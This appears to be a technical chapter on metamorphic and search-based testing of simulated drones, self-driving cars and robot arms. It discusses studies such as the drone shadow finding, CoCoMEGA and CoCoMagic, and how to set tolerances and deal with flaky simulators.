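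Lindvall and Ganesan's team checked the toolkit against itself by sending it different queries that should return equivalent answers. In an invented example, the readings from 10:00 to 12:00 should be the same as those from 10:00 to 11:00 combined with those from 11:00 to 12:00. If a reading taken at exactly 11:00 appears twice, or not at all, then at least one of the three answers is wrong or the toolkit has an undocumented rule about boundaries.

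In a follow-up, *Agile metamorphic model-based testing* (2016), Lindvall, Ganesan and colleagues generated the queries automatically from a set of models, each of which encoded one or more equivalences. A separate scheme generated time stamps and paired them, adding another kind of equivalence to every query. They judged the approach worth the effort because it found defects without an elaborate system for predicting correct answers.

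The group's earlier models for the messaging framework both generated the tests and predicted their results. The models for the Data Access Toolkit only had to generate equivalent queries. Not having to predict results made the approach suitable for drones, whose correct behaviour is even harder to predict. The equivalence is less certain for drones, though, because two flights through the same scene at different angles should match only if the angle doesn't affect anything that matters.

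### The drone study

In May 2017, Lindvall and colleagues presented the drone study at a workshop on metamorphic testing in Buenos Aires. They had built a simulated world in Unity, a program for making video games, in which an autonomous drone had to fly past stationary obstacles. The researchers varied the formation of the obstacles, rotated and shifted the scenes, and expected the drone to behave consistently in all versions of a scene. According to Adigun and colleagues, the researchers assessed the drone's paths with shape-matching algorithms, which measure how closely two curves agree.

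The drone sometimes behaved inconsistently, and the differences led the researchers to several defects. One was in the sense-and-avoid algorithm, which detects obstacles and steers round them. The algorithm was sensitive to certain numerical values, and this made the drone crash under some conditions.

Rotation and translation are good ways to find this kind of fault. They keep the distances between objects the same but change almost every coordinate, so a drone that reacts to the coordinates themselves will behave differently. For example, a program might calculate a wall's direction by dividing its north-south extent by its east-west extent. If the wall runs exactly north to south, the program divides by zero or by a tiny rounding error and gets a useless result, but it works if the wall is rotated by one degree.

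The choice of angles then affects which faults the tests find. Twelve headings at intervals of 30 degrees include the quarter turns at which the invented program fails, while twelve random headings would almost certainly miss them. The regular headings would never find a fault that occurs only between 41 and 44 degrees, but twelve random ones would have roughly a one in ten chance. Using both regular and random headings seems sensible.

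The simulator can also cause differences of this kind. Unity stores positions as 32-bit numbers, so at ten kilometres from the origin it can't distinguish points less than about a millimetre apart. If a tester moves a scene far enough, rounding can slightly change the distances between its objects.

### The shadow on the landing pad

The other well-documented finding appeared after hundreds of runs with different rotations, in some of which the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had rotated all the objects in the scene but not the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad, and the drone's vision system could not handle it. They solved the problem by using a vision sensor that was less sensitive to changes in lighting.

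Strictly speaking, the drone had not violated the relation. The relation applies only if the whole scene is rotated, and the sun had been left in place.

A strict tester might therefore have dismissed the bad landings as a false alarm, rotated the sun with everything else and started again. Every shadow would then have kept its place relative to the pad. If the pad was in sunlight in the reference flight, it would have been in sunlight in every other flight, and the corrected suite would never have found the weakness. The mistake in the transformation had in effect created an unplanned test of whether the drone could land when the light came from another direction. A drone that works outdoors should be able to do this, so the failure was real.

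Testers still need to be careful with transformations. If the researchers had forgotten to rotate the wind with the rest of the scenario, even a correct drone might have flown a different path. When a difference comes from something the tester didn't rotate, the tester should ask whether a correct drone would have coped with it. If so, the tester has found both a fault and a new relation, and can then test the two relations separately, rotating everything including the sun in one set of flights and moving only the sun in the other.

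Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, planned such a test from the start. They tested simulated robots that take typed instructions and choose their movements from camera images. One of their five relations changes the brightness of the scene slightly and requires the robot to follow nearly the same path. Another moves only the object that the robot is supposed to reach, by a distance ‖Δp‖, and requires the distance D between the two paths to satisfy

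α‖Δp‖ ≤ D ≤ β‖Δp‖.

A robot that ignores the move fails the lower bound, and one that overreacts fails the upper bound. Both relations deliberately change only one part of the scene, which the 2017 rotation did by accident.

When a test moves only the sun, the sun's height matters as well as its direction. Suppose the pad is four metres behind a wall three metres high. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, the wall casts a shadow 5.2 metres long, which reaches the pad when the sun is in certain directions. At 60 degrees the shadow is only 1.7 metres long and never reaches the pad. A suite with the sun fixed at 60 degrees could rotate the scene through every heading without exposing the fault.

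The metamorphic relation's contribution to these two findings is debatable. A crash is obvious from a single flight, and a bad landing usually is too, so ordinary checks on each flight would probably have flagged both. The relation gave testers a reason to fly the same scene at hundreds of angles, which few would otherwise do, and a strong hint about the cause. If the drone gets past a formation at eleven headings and crashes at the twelfth, the formation itself isn't too difficult.

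According to Adigun and colleagues, the approach showed potential for identifying corner cases and so increased the researchers' confidence in the drone. Finding a fault is, by itself, a reason to trust a drone less. Whether the added confidence was justified therefore depends on what happened after the repairs and on how likely the test suite was to catch any remaining faults.

### An example with 360 flights

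The following numbers are invented, and do not describe the 2017 study. A tester draws five formations of obstacles from a model. The suite flies each formation at 12 headings, 30 degrees apart, and at 6 positions on the map:

5 × 12 × 6 = 360 flights.

Each formation has 12 × 6 = 72 flights. The tester chooses one of them, say the flight at heading 0 and position 1, as the reference, and compares the other 71 with it. That gives 5 × 71 = 355 comparisons across the five formations. At two minutes a flight, the suite takes 12 hours on one machine. Shrinah and colleagues ran every flight three times and averaged the results because their simulator did not give identical results each time. Doing the same here would take 36 hours.

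The pattern of violations can help identify the fault. Suppose the drone always swerves too widely at heading 90 but flies properly at every other heading. Then the 30 flights at heading 90 differ from their references, so 30 of the 355 comparisons fail. Now suppose it swerves too widely only at heading 0. All five references are then wrong. The other 25 flights at heading 0 are wrong in the same way and pass, while the 330 good flights at other headings fail. The same number of faulty flights produces eleven times as many violations, and a tester looking only at the total might conclude that the drone was useless. Sorting the failed comparisons by heading would reveal the mistake.

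Comparing every flight with every other flight in its formation avoids relying on a single reference. Each formation then has 72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 comparisons, or 12,780 in total. The extra comparisons require more computing but no more flights, and they make it easier to see which flights differ from the rest. They do not help the suite detect new kinds of fault, because a drone that swerves too widely in all 360 flights passes every comparison under either scheme.

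A larger model makes the suite grow quickly. With four directions for the sun and three weights for the cargo, the 360 flights become 4,320, which take six days at two minutes each. Testers often respond by covering pairs of values instead of every combination. In the original example, 72 well-chosen flights, a fifth of the 360, are enough to include every heading with every position, and every formation with every heading and with every position. But if a fault appears only with one particular formation at one particular heading and position, there is only a one in five chance that the 72 flights include that combination.

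Even the full suite has less variety than its size suggests, since all 360 flights come from the same five formations.

### What coverage of the model leaves out

The 360 flights cover every combination in the invented model, but nothing outside it. The model has no wind or moving obstacles (Lindvall and colleagues left both for future work in their own study), and full coverage does not reveal that they are missing. Similarly, a tester who had never thought of the sun could have reached 100% coverage on every measure without learning anything about shadows.

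A model can also omit things about the drone itself. Shrinah and colleagues point out that two stretches of a mission can have exactly the same geometry and still produce different flights, because the drone's response may depend on its speed and heading as it arrives, the internal state of its controller, and what it did on earlier stretches. They had trained a neural network to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle on one straight flight. They then rotated and shifted stretches of three other missions to match that flight, and measured the network's typical error:

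| Mission | Passes through the obstacle area | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Original straight flight | 1 | 0.50 m |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m |

If matching geometry were enough, the errors should have been about the same. Shrinah and colleagues attribute the difference to the additional passes, on which the drone can meet the same obstacles again. This explanation is plausible but rests on three missions. The network had also helped select the flights on those missions as likely near misses, which could itself have increased the errors. A practical precaution for a metamorphic test of a single stretch is to start both flights with the same speed, relative heading and controller state.

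Coverage figures can also mislead if the tool calculates them from the planned paths. A generator may place a wall to make the drone enter the avoiding state, but if the drone passes the wall at a comfortable distance, the flight counts towards coverage of a transition that never happened. Shrinah and colleagues saw a related effect when they measured their tests by the rules of a 2026 drone-testing competition. Their obstacle layouts were the most varied of any entry on each of the three missions, but their flight paths ranked only third or fourth for variety. One explanation they offer is that their obstacles were fairly small, so the drone barely had to deviate. It is safer to record which states the drone actually entered and calculate coverage from that.

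Some researchers measure coverage by situations instead of by the drone's own states. Proma (2025), in *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing*, is developing such a method for a drone in a mine, where there is no GPS or sunlight and a person may be standing in a corner. This kind of measure would show that the suite contains no flights with a person in the drone's way, but only if the list of situations includes people. The walls, machinery, dust and people in a mine can be arranged in endless ways, and the list has to be finite, so the tester must still decide which differences matter.

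## Searching for failures that random variation misses

A suite can include every situation on the tester's list and still miss a fault, because some faults appear only when several unusual conditions coincide. Suppose a drone misses its landing pad only when the sun is low, the crosswind is strong and the cargo is heavy. A generator that draws scenes at random produces each of these conditions in 1 run in 20. If the conditions are independent, all three coincide in

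1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000

of the runs. At two minutes a run, a tester would wait eleven days on average for the first one. A suite of 200 random runs would have about a 2.5% chance of including it.

Spacing the scenes evenly doesn't help much, because twenty values for each of the three conditions again give 8,000 combinations. Covering every pair of values, rather than every combination of three, takes as few as 400 scenes but would probably miss the combination that matters.

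A search can be much faster than random choice if the drone's behaviour gets worse with each added condition. Suppose it lands slightly off centre when the sun is low, and further off when there is also a crosswind. The tester varies the sun until the landing gets worse, which takes about 20 runs, then keeps the low sun and varies the wind for another 20, and then keeps both and varies the cargo, for a total of about 60 runs instead of 8,000. But if the drone lands perfectly until all three conditions coincide, the tester can't learn from earlier runs where to look, and the search is no faster than random choice.

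### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search automates this process. In its standard form, the program works through these steps:

1. It generates a small population of test scenes at random.
2. It runs each scene and its follow-up, and gives the pair a score for how strongly it violates the relation.
3. It selects parents, for example by drawing three scenes at random and keeping the one with the highest score.
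4. It recombines two parents, perhaps taking the weather from one and the pedestrians from the other.
5. It mutates the result by moving a car, changing a speed, or adding or removing an object.
6. It puts the new scenes in place of the old ones and returns to step 2, until it has used up its budget of simulations.

Recombination can bring together conditions that arose separately. If one scene has a low sun and another a strong crosswind, their offspring may have both.

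The search needs a score that distinguishes between degrees of violation. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, tested relations such as "if a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the car should slow down", and required a reduction of at least 20%. At each moment the score is

v′ − 0.8v,

where v is the car's speed in the source run and v′ its speed at the matching moment of the follow-up. They averaged this over the part of the drive in which the change should matter. If the car drives at 10 m/s without the pedestrian and 9 m/s with one, the score is 1. If it brakes to 7 m/s, the score is −1 and the relation holds. At 7.9 m/s the relation also holds, but the score of −0.1 is close to a violation, so the program is more likely to keep that scene and vary it further.

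### Evolving scenes and transformations separately

A standard genetic algorithm, the usual form of evolutionary search, treats a source scene and its transformation as a single unit, so it can lose a promising transformation that happened to be paired with an unpromising scene. Yousefizadeh's group built CoCoMEGA, a program that keeps scenes and transformations in separate populations. In this approach, called cooperative co-evolution, each population evolves on its own, but the program can score its members only by combining them with members of the other.

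CoCoMEGA starts with seven scenes and seven transformations and tries all 49 pairs. It then pairs each new scene with up to three transformations from an archive, and each new transformation with up to three archived scenes. Each scene gets the best score of any of its pairs, because a scene that produces a serious violation with one transformation is worth keeping even if the others have no effect. A transformation can combine several changes, such as adding a pedestrian and turning day into night, as long as the car should respond to all of them in the same way.

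Evolutionary searches tend to fill up with near copies of their best scene. To prevent this, CoCoMEGA cancels the score of any scene that is too similar to a better one. Its archives hold the best member of each population together with the members that differ most from it and from each other.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested CoCoMEGA on Interfuser, a driving system that combines camera and lidar data and ranked near the top of a public leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator. They compared it with a standard genetic algorithm and with random choice, running each method ten times with a budget of 200 simulations. These are the average results for five relations that require the car to slow down:

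| | CoCoMEGA | Standard genetic algorithm | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct violations with a score above 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of the five relations violated with a score above 1.5 | 56% | 40% | 22% |
| Hours per run | 2.50 | 2.91 | 2.57 |

Two violations count as distinct if their scenes differ by more than a set amount in weather, objects and positions. Averaged over all the thresholds tested, CoCoMEGA found 83% more distinct violations than the genetic algorithm and 87% more than random choice. Random choice did better at finding mild violations in very different scenes, so a tester who wants a broad first look at a system may not need a search.

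The measures against near copies seem to matter most to CoCoMEGA's advantage. With them, it found 91% more distinct violations than without them, about the same margin as it had over the other two methods. Evolution alone doesn't explain the advantage, since the standard genetic algorithm did no better than random choice in the first row. It would have been useful to test the standard algorithm with the same measures added.

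Three safety engineers then watched the 50 most severe cases and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each involved a safety risk. Their average ratings were 4.52, 4.12 and 4.46. This is good evidence that the worst violations involve a safety risk, but weaker evidence about the milder ones, which the engineers didn't see.

Some of the other relations in the study are doubtful. One requires a car that is avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering within one degree of the original when the obstacle becomes larger, but a good driver may have to swerve further round a lorry than round a bicycle. A search makes this kind of problem worse because it looks for the largest violations, which may well occur in scenes where the relation doesn't apply. Testers therefore need to check preconditions more carefully when they search than when they draw scenes at random.

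### Choosing which scenes to vary next

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) describes CREAD, a system that uses violations to direct a language model as it writes test scenes. CREAD runs each scene twice, once normally and once with perception errors like those fog or darkness might cause. One component compares the two runs and records any disproportionate change in the car's behaviour, such as a collision that occurs only in the second run. Another uses these records to select which kinds of scene the language model should vary next, favouring those that have produced severe or unfamiliar failures.

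Gu's team compared CREAD with a version whose components did not share their results, and with the scene generator alone. The figures are failures per 100 scenes:

| | CREAD | Without sharing | Generator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 52 | 14 | 12 |
| Roundabout | 52 | 58 | 38 |

Sharing results made a large difference on the motorway and none on the roundabout, possibly because failures on the roundabout were already so common that the generator needed little guidance. The gap between 52 and 58 may also be due to chance, because each configuration ran for only 50 iterations. On the motorway, CREAD found many more failures than the version without sharing, but no more types of failure. Gu and colleagues describe the system as work in progress. They used a simple simulator and a car that follows fixed rules, so the results concern the search method more than the safety of any real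 driving system.

### Searching for differences between two versions

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, adapted CoCoMEGA to compare two versions of the same system, as engineers might want to do after a repair. The new program, CoCoMagic, runs every source scene and follow-up on both versions. If E is the strength of the violation, the score is

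|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|.

A pair that both versions violate equally scores zero. The absolute value means that the search finds improvements as well as deteriorations.

They compared the published version of Interfuser with one they retrained on additional data. In one case, the transformation placed a pedestrian on a crossing ahead of the car and changed the weather from clear to rainy. The published version stopped at a safe distance. The retrained version kept going and passed close to the pedestrian.

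Each method ran ten times with a budget of 500 scene evaluations. The differences in behaviour that CoCoMagic found had an average score of 1.55, compared with 1.01 for a standard genetic algorithm and 1.11 for random choice. At moderate thresholds for severity and variety, it found nearly twice as many distinct differences as either. Each CoCoMagic run took 7.44 hours on four parallel simulators. The other methods took about nine hours, partly because they produced more impossible scenes, such as ones with overlapping objects. When Yousefizadeh and colleagues required the scenes to be very different from one another but accepted milder differences in behaviour, the genetic algorithm did better than CoCoMagic.

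A program that keeps the highest scores from hundreds of simulations will tend to keep flukes, because the simulator can produce different results for the same test. CoCoMagic therefore reruns any promising case twice and takes the median of the three scores. This removed 53 of 412 apparent differences, or about 13%.

CoCoMagic also summarises its findings as rules engineers can read. One rule from the Interfuser comparison was that the new version did worse when the car was moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left was extremely close. Four industry experts rated ten of the rules at 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. But the rules are rough guides. When the researchers used them to predict the scores of new cases, the average error was 0.71, which is large compared with an average score of 1.55.

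### The objection that nobody will meet these scenes

A search favours any scene that scores highly, however odd. It might place a pedestrian, a badly parked lorry and a stationary motorcycle at the same junction at midnight in heavy rain, and engineers could spend a week on a failure that no customer will ever see. Yousefizadeh's group criticised CoCoMEGA for this when they introduced its successor, noting that many of CoCoMEGA's scenes could fall outside the conditions in which the system operates. Even a search restricted to plausible scenes would not show how often the car fails in ordinary use, because it deliberately selects for failures.

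A strange scene can still reveal an ordinary fault. To check, the tester can remove the odd elements one at a time, rerunning the test after each change. If the car still hits the pedestrian without the lorry, the motorcycle and the rain, the fault doesn't depend on them. If removing the lorry prevents the collision, the engineers can decide whether a lorry is likely to park there. This takes only a few extra runs per failure, but the search has already used simulations on implausible scenes.

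CoCoMagic can instead keep the search close to recorded scenes. Yousefizadeh and colleagues collected about 800 of these while Interfuser drove through four simulated towns in eight kinds of weather and light. If a test's distance D from the nearest recorded scene exceeds a limit θ, the program divides its score by

e^(6.66(D − θ)).

A test that exceeds the limit by 0.1 loses about half its score, and one that exceeds it by 0.5 loses more than 96%. The program can also take its first population from the recorded scenes instead of generating it at random. The researchers tried each measure separately and then both together:

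| | Average distance from a recorded scene | Distinct differences found | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 2.94 | baseline | 1.41 |
| Distance penalty | 2.73 | 4% fewer | 1.35 |
| Recorded starting scenes | 1.89 | 21% fewer | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.55 | 34% fewer | 0.91 |

(The average scores are lower than the 1.55 reported earlier partly because they include some milder cases.)

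The starting scenes matter far more than the penalty. Using both cuts the distance by 47%, but the search then finds a third fewer differences, and those it finds are about a third less severe. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a team that has time to investigate only ten failures before a release. A team looking for rare disasters should probably also run the search without restrictions, because a rare but possible accident may look nothing like the recordings.

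Tests count as "realistic" here if they are close to recordings from a simulator, so they resemble other simulated drives and may not resemble real traffic. The distance measure is also lenient, because only one of the two scenes in a test has to resemble a recording. A test with an ordinary source scene counts as realistic even if the transformation makes that scene peculiar, and the car often fails in the transformed scene.

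Another way to stay close to ordinary driving is to start from a drive that nearly went wrong. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) search simulated drives without failures for moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian almost crossed the car's path. Their program, Foresee, cuts out a short section around each near miss, then replaces the other vehicle with a different model or changes its steering. Foresee exposed 128.7% more failures than a version that chose the moments at random, and found them 2.49 times as fast. It looks for collisions and doesn't use metamorphic relations, but a tester could use the same short sections as source tests. Its realism checks are fairly weak. They keep vehicles from overlapping at the start, but the new steering angle can be anything the simulator accepts, so the other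 car may swerve in a way that few drivers would.

### Starting from a real flight

Surrealist, a method for testing drones, uses the log of a real flight to reproduce that flight in a simulator, then alters the scene to make it harder for the drone. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, introduced the method in 2023 under the name SURREAL.

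For the first stage, they flew a drone past a cargo container in an empty car park. The program received the flight log but not the container's size or position. It placed a box in the simulator and adjusted it until the simulated drone followed nearly the same path as the real one. This search is simpler than an evolutionary one because the program improves a single scene instead of a population. For example, it tries moving the box four metres in each direction and keeps the better result. It doubles the step after several successful moves in the same direction and halves it when neither direction helps.

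From one starting position, the largest gap between the real and simulated paths fell from 6.87 to 1.14 metres on average. From another, it fell from 2.25 to 1.05 metres. By a different measure of distance, the real and simulated paths were about as close as those of two simulated flights through an identical scene, so there was little room for improvement. But the program arrived at different boxes in different repetitions. Several scenes can evidently produce the same path, so matching the flight does not guarantee that the simulated car park matches the real one. If the simulated box is much taller than the real container, the same small change to both scenes could affect the two flights differently.

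In the second stage, the drone had to fly past a building. The program added a second obstacle and moved it around to bring the drone as close as possible to either the building or the obstacle. In all ten repetitions, the program found a scene in which the drone sometimes crashed. On average, the drone crashed in 25% of the simulations of these scenes, whereas in the starting scene it had kept about 3.4 metres away. The program needed about 37 evaluations of ten simulations each, or roughly four hours.

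The drone got into trouble when the gap between the two obstacles was wide enough to make its choice of route vary from one flight to the next. When the obstacles stood closer together, it reliably flew round both. A tester who assumed that narrower gaps are always harder would have tested the wrong positions.

These results do not yet show that starting from real flights solves the problem of realism. For the second stage, Khatiri and colleagues started from a flight they had set up in the simulator, not the one they had copied from the car park. They also compared the final scenes only with the starting scene, so the experiment doesn't show whether placing the second obstacle at random would have found crashes just as quickly.

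In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, the first author, MazraehKhatiri (2026), later extends the method to also change the points on the drone's route, and reports adapting it to a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. During a six-month trial, the method uncovered weaknesses in the robot's navigation that manual testing had missed, and the company adopted it as a check before each software release. ANYbotics' engineers evidently found the failures realistic enough to be worth fixing, which is a more practical test of realism than distance from a recording.

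## Deciding whether a difference between runs is a failure

Repeated flights through the same scene differ slightly, so a program that required identical paths would report a violation for almost every pair of flights. If it instead allowed a gap of five metres, it would report hardly any. The tester therefore has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as the same behaviour, and then work out what caused each difference that exceeds it.

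### Measuring the gap between two paths

One way to compare two flights is to measure how far apart the drones are at each moment. But if the second drone hovers for three seconds before setting off at two metres per second, it will be six metres behind for most of the flight, even if it follows the same path.

The Fréchet distance avoids this problem. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog walking along the other, with a leash between them. Each can speed up, slow down or stop, but neither can go back towards the start of its path. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. For paths P and Q,

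d(P, Q) = min over α, β of [ max over t of |P(α(t)) − Q(β(t))| ],

where α(t) and β(t) describe how far along their paths the two walkers are at time t. For the drone that hovered, the distance is zero.

The Fréchet distance also takes account of the order in which a drone visits places. Suppose one drone flies straight along a 20-metre line, while another flies 12 metres along it, returns to the 6-metre mark and then flies to the end. Every point on the second path lies on the first, so a measure that only looked for the nearest point would find no difference. The Fréchet distance is three metres, because the person on the first path stays closest to the dog on the second by waiting at the 9-metre mark while the dog goes from 12 back to 6.

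The distance between two paths depends on the moment when they differ most, so a brief swerve of two metres counts as about two metres even if the rest of the paths match. Testers usually want this, because a drone can hit a wall during a brief swerve, but one bad position reading in the log has the same effect on the distance. The measure also ignores time, so a drone that takes twice as long over the same path will pass unless the test has a separate tolerance for flight time.

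### Setting the tolerance from repeated runs

To find out how much flights vary by chance, the tester can repeat the source test unchanged. Suppose the tester flies it 198 times, groups the flights into 99 separate pairs, measures the distance between the two flights in each pair, and takes the largest distance, say 0.6 metres, as the tolerance. If the transformation makes no difference to the drone, a new pair made up of a source flight and a follow-up flight is just like the other 99. Each of the 100 pairs is then equally likely to have the largest distance, so the new pair has a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance.

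At two minutes each, 198 flights take 6.6 hours. Twenty flights would take only 40 minutes and give 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, but the pairs would share flights. A single odd flight would appear in 19 of them, making the resulting tolerance much less reliable.

The spread also depends on the scene. A drone facing a gap between two obstacles may fly through it on one run and around it on the next, so its paths are sometimes 0.3 metres apart and sometimes five. A tolerance measured in an open field would produce constant false alarms at the gap, while one wide enough for the gap would hide most faults in the open field. The tolerance therefore needs to be measured from repeated flights through each arrangement of obstacles. Where repeated flights of the same test split between two routes, it is better to compare something other than the paths, such as how close the drone comes to an obstacle.

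The tolerance must also be small enough to detect differences that matter. If a drone normally passes a wall at half a metre, a tolerance of 0.6 metres would allow a follow-up flight that hits the wall. An ordinary collision check would catch that, but not a flight that missed the wall by a centimetre. If the chance variation is larger than the difference the tester cares about, comparing single flights won't work.

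### Counting the false alarms

The invented suite of 360 flights produced 355 comparisons. If 1% of comparisons exceed the tolerance by chance, the expected number of false alarms is

355 × 0.01 = 3.55,

or about 3.6, even for a perfect drone. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99³⁵⁵, or about 97%. Three or four violations from this suite would therefore be weak evidence of a fault.

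Each reference flight appears in 71 of the comparisons, so they are not independent. The average is still 3.55, but the false alarms come in clusters. A typical run of the suite might have only one or two, and an occasional run might have dozens because one reference flight was unusual.

The tester can reduce false alarms by flying both halves of each violating pair again and keeping only the violations that recur. This adds around 14 minutes of flying and lowers the expected number of false alarms to 355 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.04. Widening the tolerance until the chance of any false alarm fell to 5% would take more flying, because it would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 7,100 for each comparison, and estimating that rate would take thousands of repeated flights. The wider tolerance would also hide more real faults.

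This rule would discard many intermittent faults. If a fault affects one flight in four, a single rerun will miss it three times out of four. Rerunning makes sense for small deviations, but a crash should count as a failure even if it happens only once.

### Comparing groups of runs

When behaviour varies a lot between runs, the tester can fly the source test and the follow-up ten times each, then compare the two groups. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin recommend repeating driving tests and comparing the results with a statistical test such as the Mann-Whitney U test.

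Suppose the outcome is how far from the centre of the pad the drone lands. The tester matches every source flight with every follow-up flight, which gives 100 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the follow-up flight landed further from the centre. If the transformation makes no difference, the count should be around 50, and a count of at least 77 or at most 23 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

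A tolerance is still necessary, because with enough flights the test will detect a one-centimetre difference that nobody cares about. The test can also miss a change in the spread. If every source flight lands 20 centimetres off centre, while half the follow-up flights land in the middle and half land 40 centimetres off, the count is 50. The tester should also look at the worst results.

When the groups are small, a difference in the number of crashes may be due to chance. Suppose none of the ten source flights crashes but three of the ten follow-up flights do. If the transformation had no effect and three of the 20 flights were going to crash anyway, there would be about an 11% chance that all three were follow-ups. This is only weak evidence that the transformation caused the crashes, but the engineers still need to find out why the drone crashed.

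Flying all 360 tests ten times would take 120 hours, so most testers will want to use this method only on suspicious pairs. Applying it to all 355 comparisons at the 5% level would also produce about 18 false alarms.

### How often simulated tests change their outcome

Engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others even though neither the test nor the system has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured flakiness in five combinations of simulator, driving software and type of test. It distinguished hard flakiness, in which the verdict changes, from soft flakiness, in which only the score varies. Depending on the combination, between 4% and 68% of tests had notable variation in their scores, and between 1% and 74% changed verdict.

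In one simulated scene, the car avoided a bicycle on one run and hit it on another, and both runs looked realistic. In another scene, the car drove normally on one run, but on a later run it left the road for no apparent reason, entered a car park and crashed into a building. A tester might reasonably suspect the simulator in the second case, but the collision with the bicycle would be harder to dismiss.

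Flakiness can hide failures as well as produce false alarms. When Amini and colleagues ran each randomly generated test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than when they ran each test once.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 scenes ten times each in CARLA, and the outcome varied between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, it varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenes. The two experiments used different driving software and different scenes, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference. The outcome included the number of offences of each kind, so a scene with one collision on the first run and two on the second counted as varying, even though the car failed both times. The share of CARLA scenes that switched between passing and failing is therefore at most 43.6% and probably lower.

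Comparing logs of repeated runs can show where the variation came from. Each log alternates between observations, which the simulator sends to the driving software, and actions, which the software sends back. If the first difference between two logs is in an observation, the simulator introduced it, and if it is in an action, the driving software did. In CARLA, the logs differed within the first three observations in 217 of the 220 scenes, which suggests that most of the variation began while the simulator was setting up the scene.

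This method identifies the source of the variation, but does not show whether the car dealt with it properly. Suppose the simulator starts a neighbouring car two centimetres further forward in a second run, and the car under test hits it. The simulator introduced the difference, but the car under test is still unsafe if it avoids a collision only when its neighbour is in exactly the right place.

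Testers should therefore be reluctant to discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes discarding the 1% to 5% of tests that gave inconsistent results. That may be reasonable when assembling a dataset, but it could remove the scenes in which a car is close to failure. For example, the drone that crashed in a quarter of its flights between two obstacles would have produced a flaky test.

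Shortening a flaky test can make the failure easier to reproduce. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) did this for a lift controller, a wheeled robot and a robot arm in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Their program removes part of a test, runs what remains several times and checks statistically whether the same kind of failure still occurs. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they contained fewer events that could vary by chance. For example, if a drone fails at its eighth obstacle, a tester could try starting the flight just before the seventh.

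### Robot arms at three tolerances

The study of language-directed robot arms mentioned earlier shows how much the choice of tolerance can affect the results. Valle and colleagues tested five models (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) on two simulated robots in four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it inside another.

An ordinary task check used the positions of the objects to decide whether the robot had succeeded. To pass the picking-up task, for instance, the robot had to lift the object at least two centimetres for five consecutive frames. The researchers also applied five metamorphic relations. Besides the changes of brightness and target position described earlier, they used these three:

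- Replacing the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick", should leave the path nearly the same.
- Adding an object that is not in the way should leave the path nearly the same.
- Negating the instruction, as in "don't pick the apple", should change the path by at least a minimum amount.

They used only source tests that had passed the task check, because starting from failed runs could have inflated the number of failures the relations appeared to find. This left 1,864 source tests. Applying all five relations to each gave 9,320 follow-up tests, on which the researchers ran the task check again. They compared paths by Fréchet distance at three tolerances, and each method caught these numbers of failures:

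| Tolerance | Task check only | Relation only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.1 m) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,822 |
| Medium (0.2 m) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 6,286 |
| Loose (0.3 m) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 5,177 |

(The paper prints 8882 instead of 882, but its own total of 5,177 shows that this is a misprint.)

The task check does not depend on the tolerance, and adding the first and third columns gives 4,295 task failures in every row. The robots therefore failed 46% of the follow-up tests, although they had succeeded in every source test. (At the loose tolerance, two-thirds of these failures satisfied the relation, which matters for what a pass is worth.)

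The number of violations fell from 7,182 at the strict tolerance to 2,300 at the loose one, or from 77% of the follow-up tests to 25%. We can learn little about the quality of the robots from these shares, because the researchers chose tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis of their results, then adjusted them with help from experts. If a tolerance is close to the median distance, about half the pairs will exceed it, however good the robots are.

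Repeating the unchanged source tests would have provided a more independent standard for judging differences. Some of these models, including π0 and GR00T-N1.5, start from random noise and refine it into a movement, so a robot may take a different path on a second attempt at the same instruction. Without repeats, it is hard to tell how many of the 0.15-metre differences came from the added object or the new verb and how many would have happened anyway.

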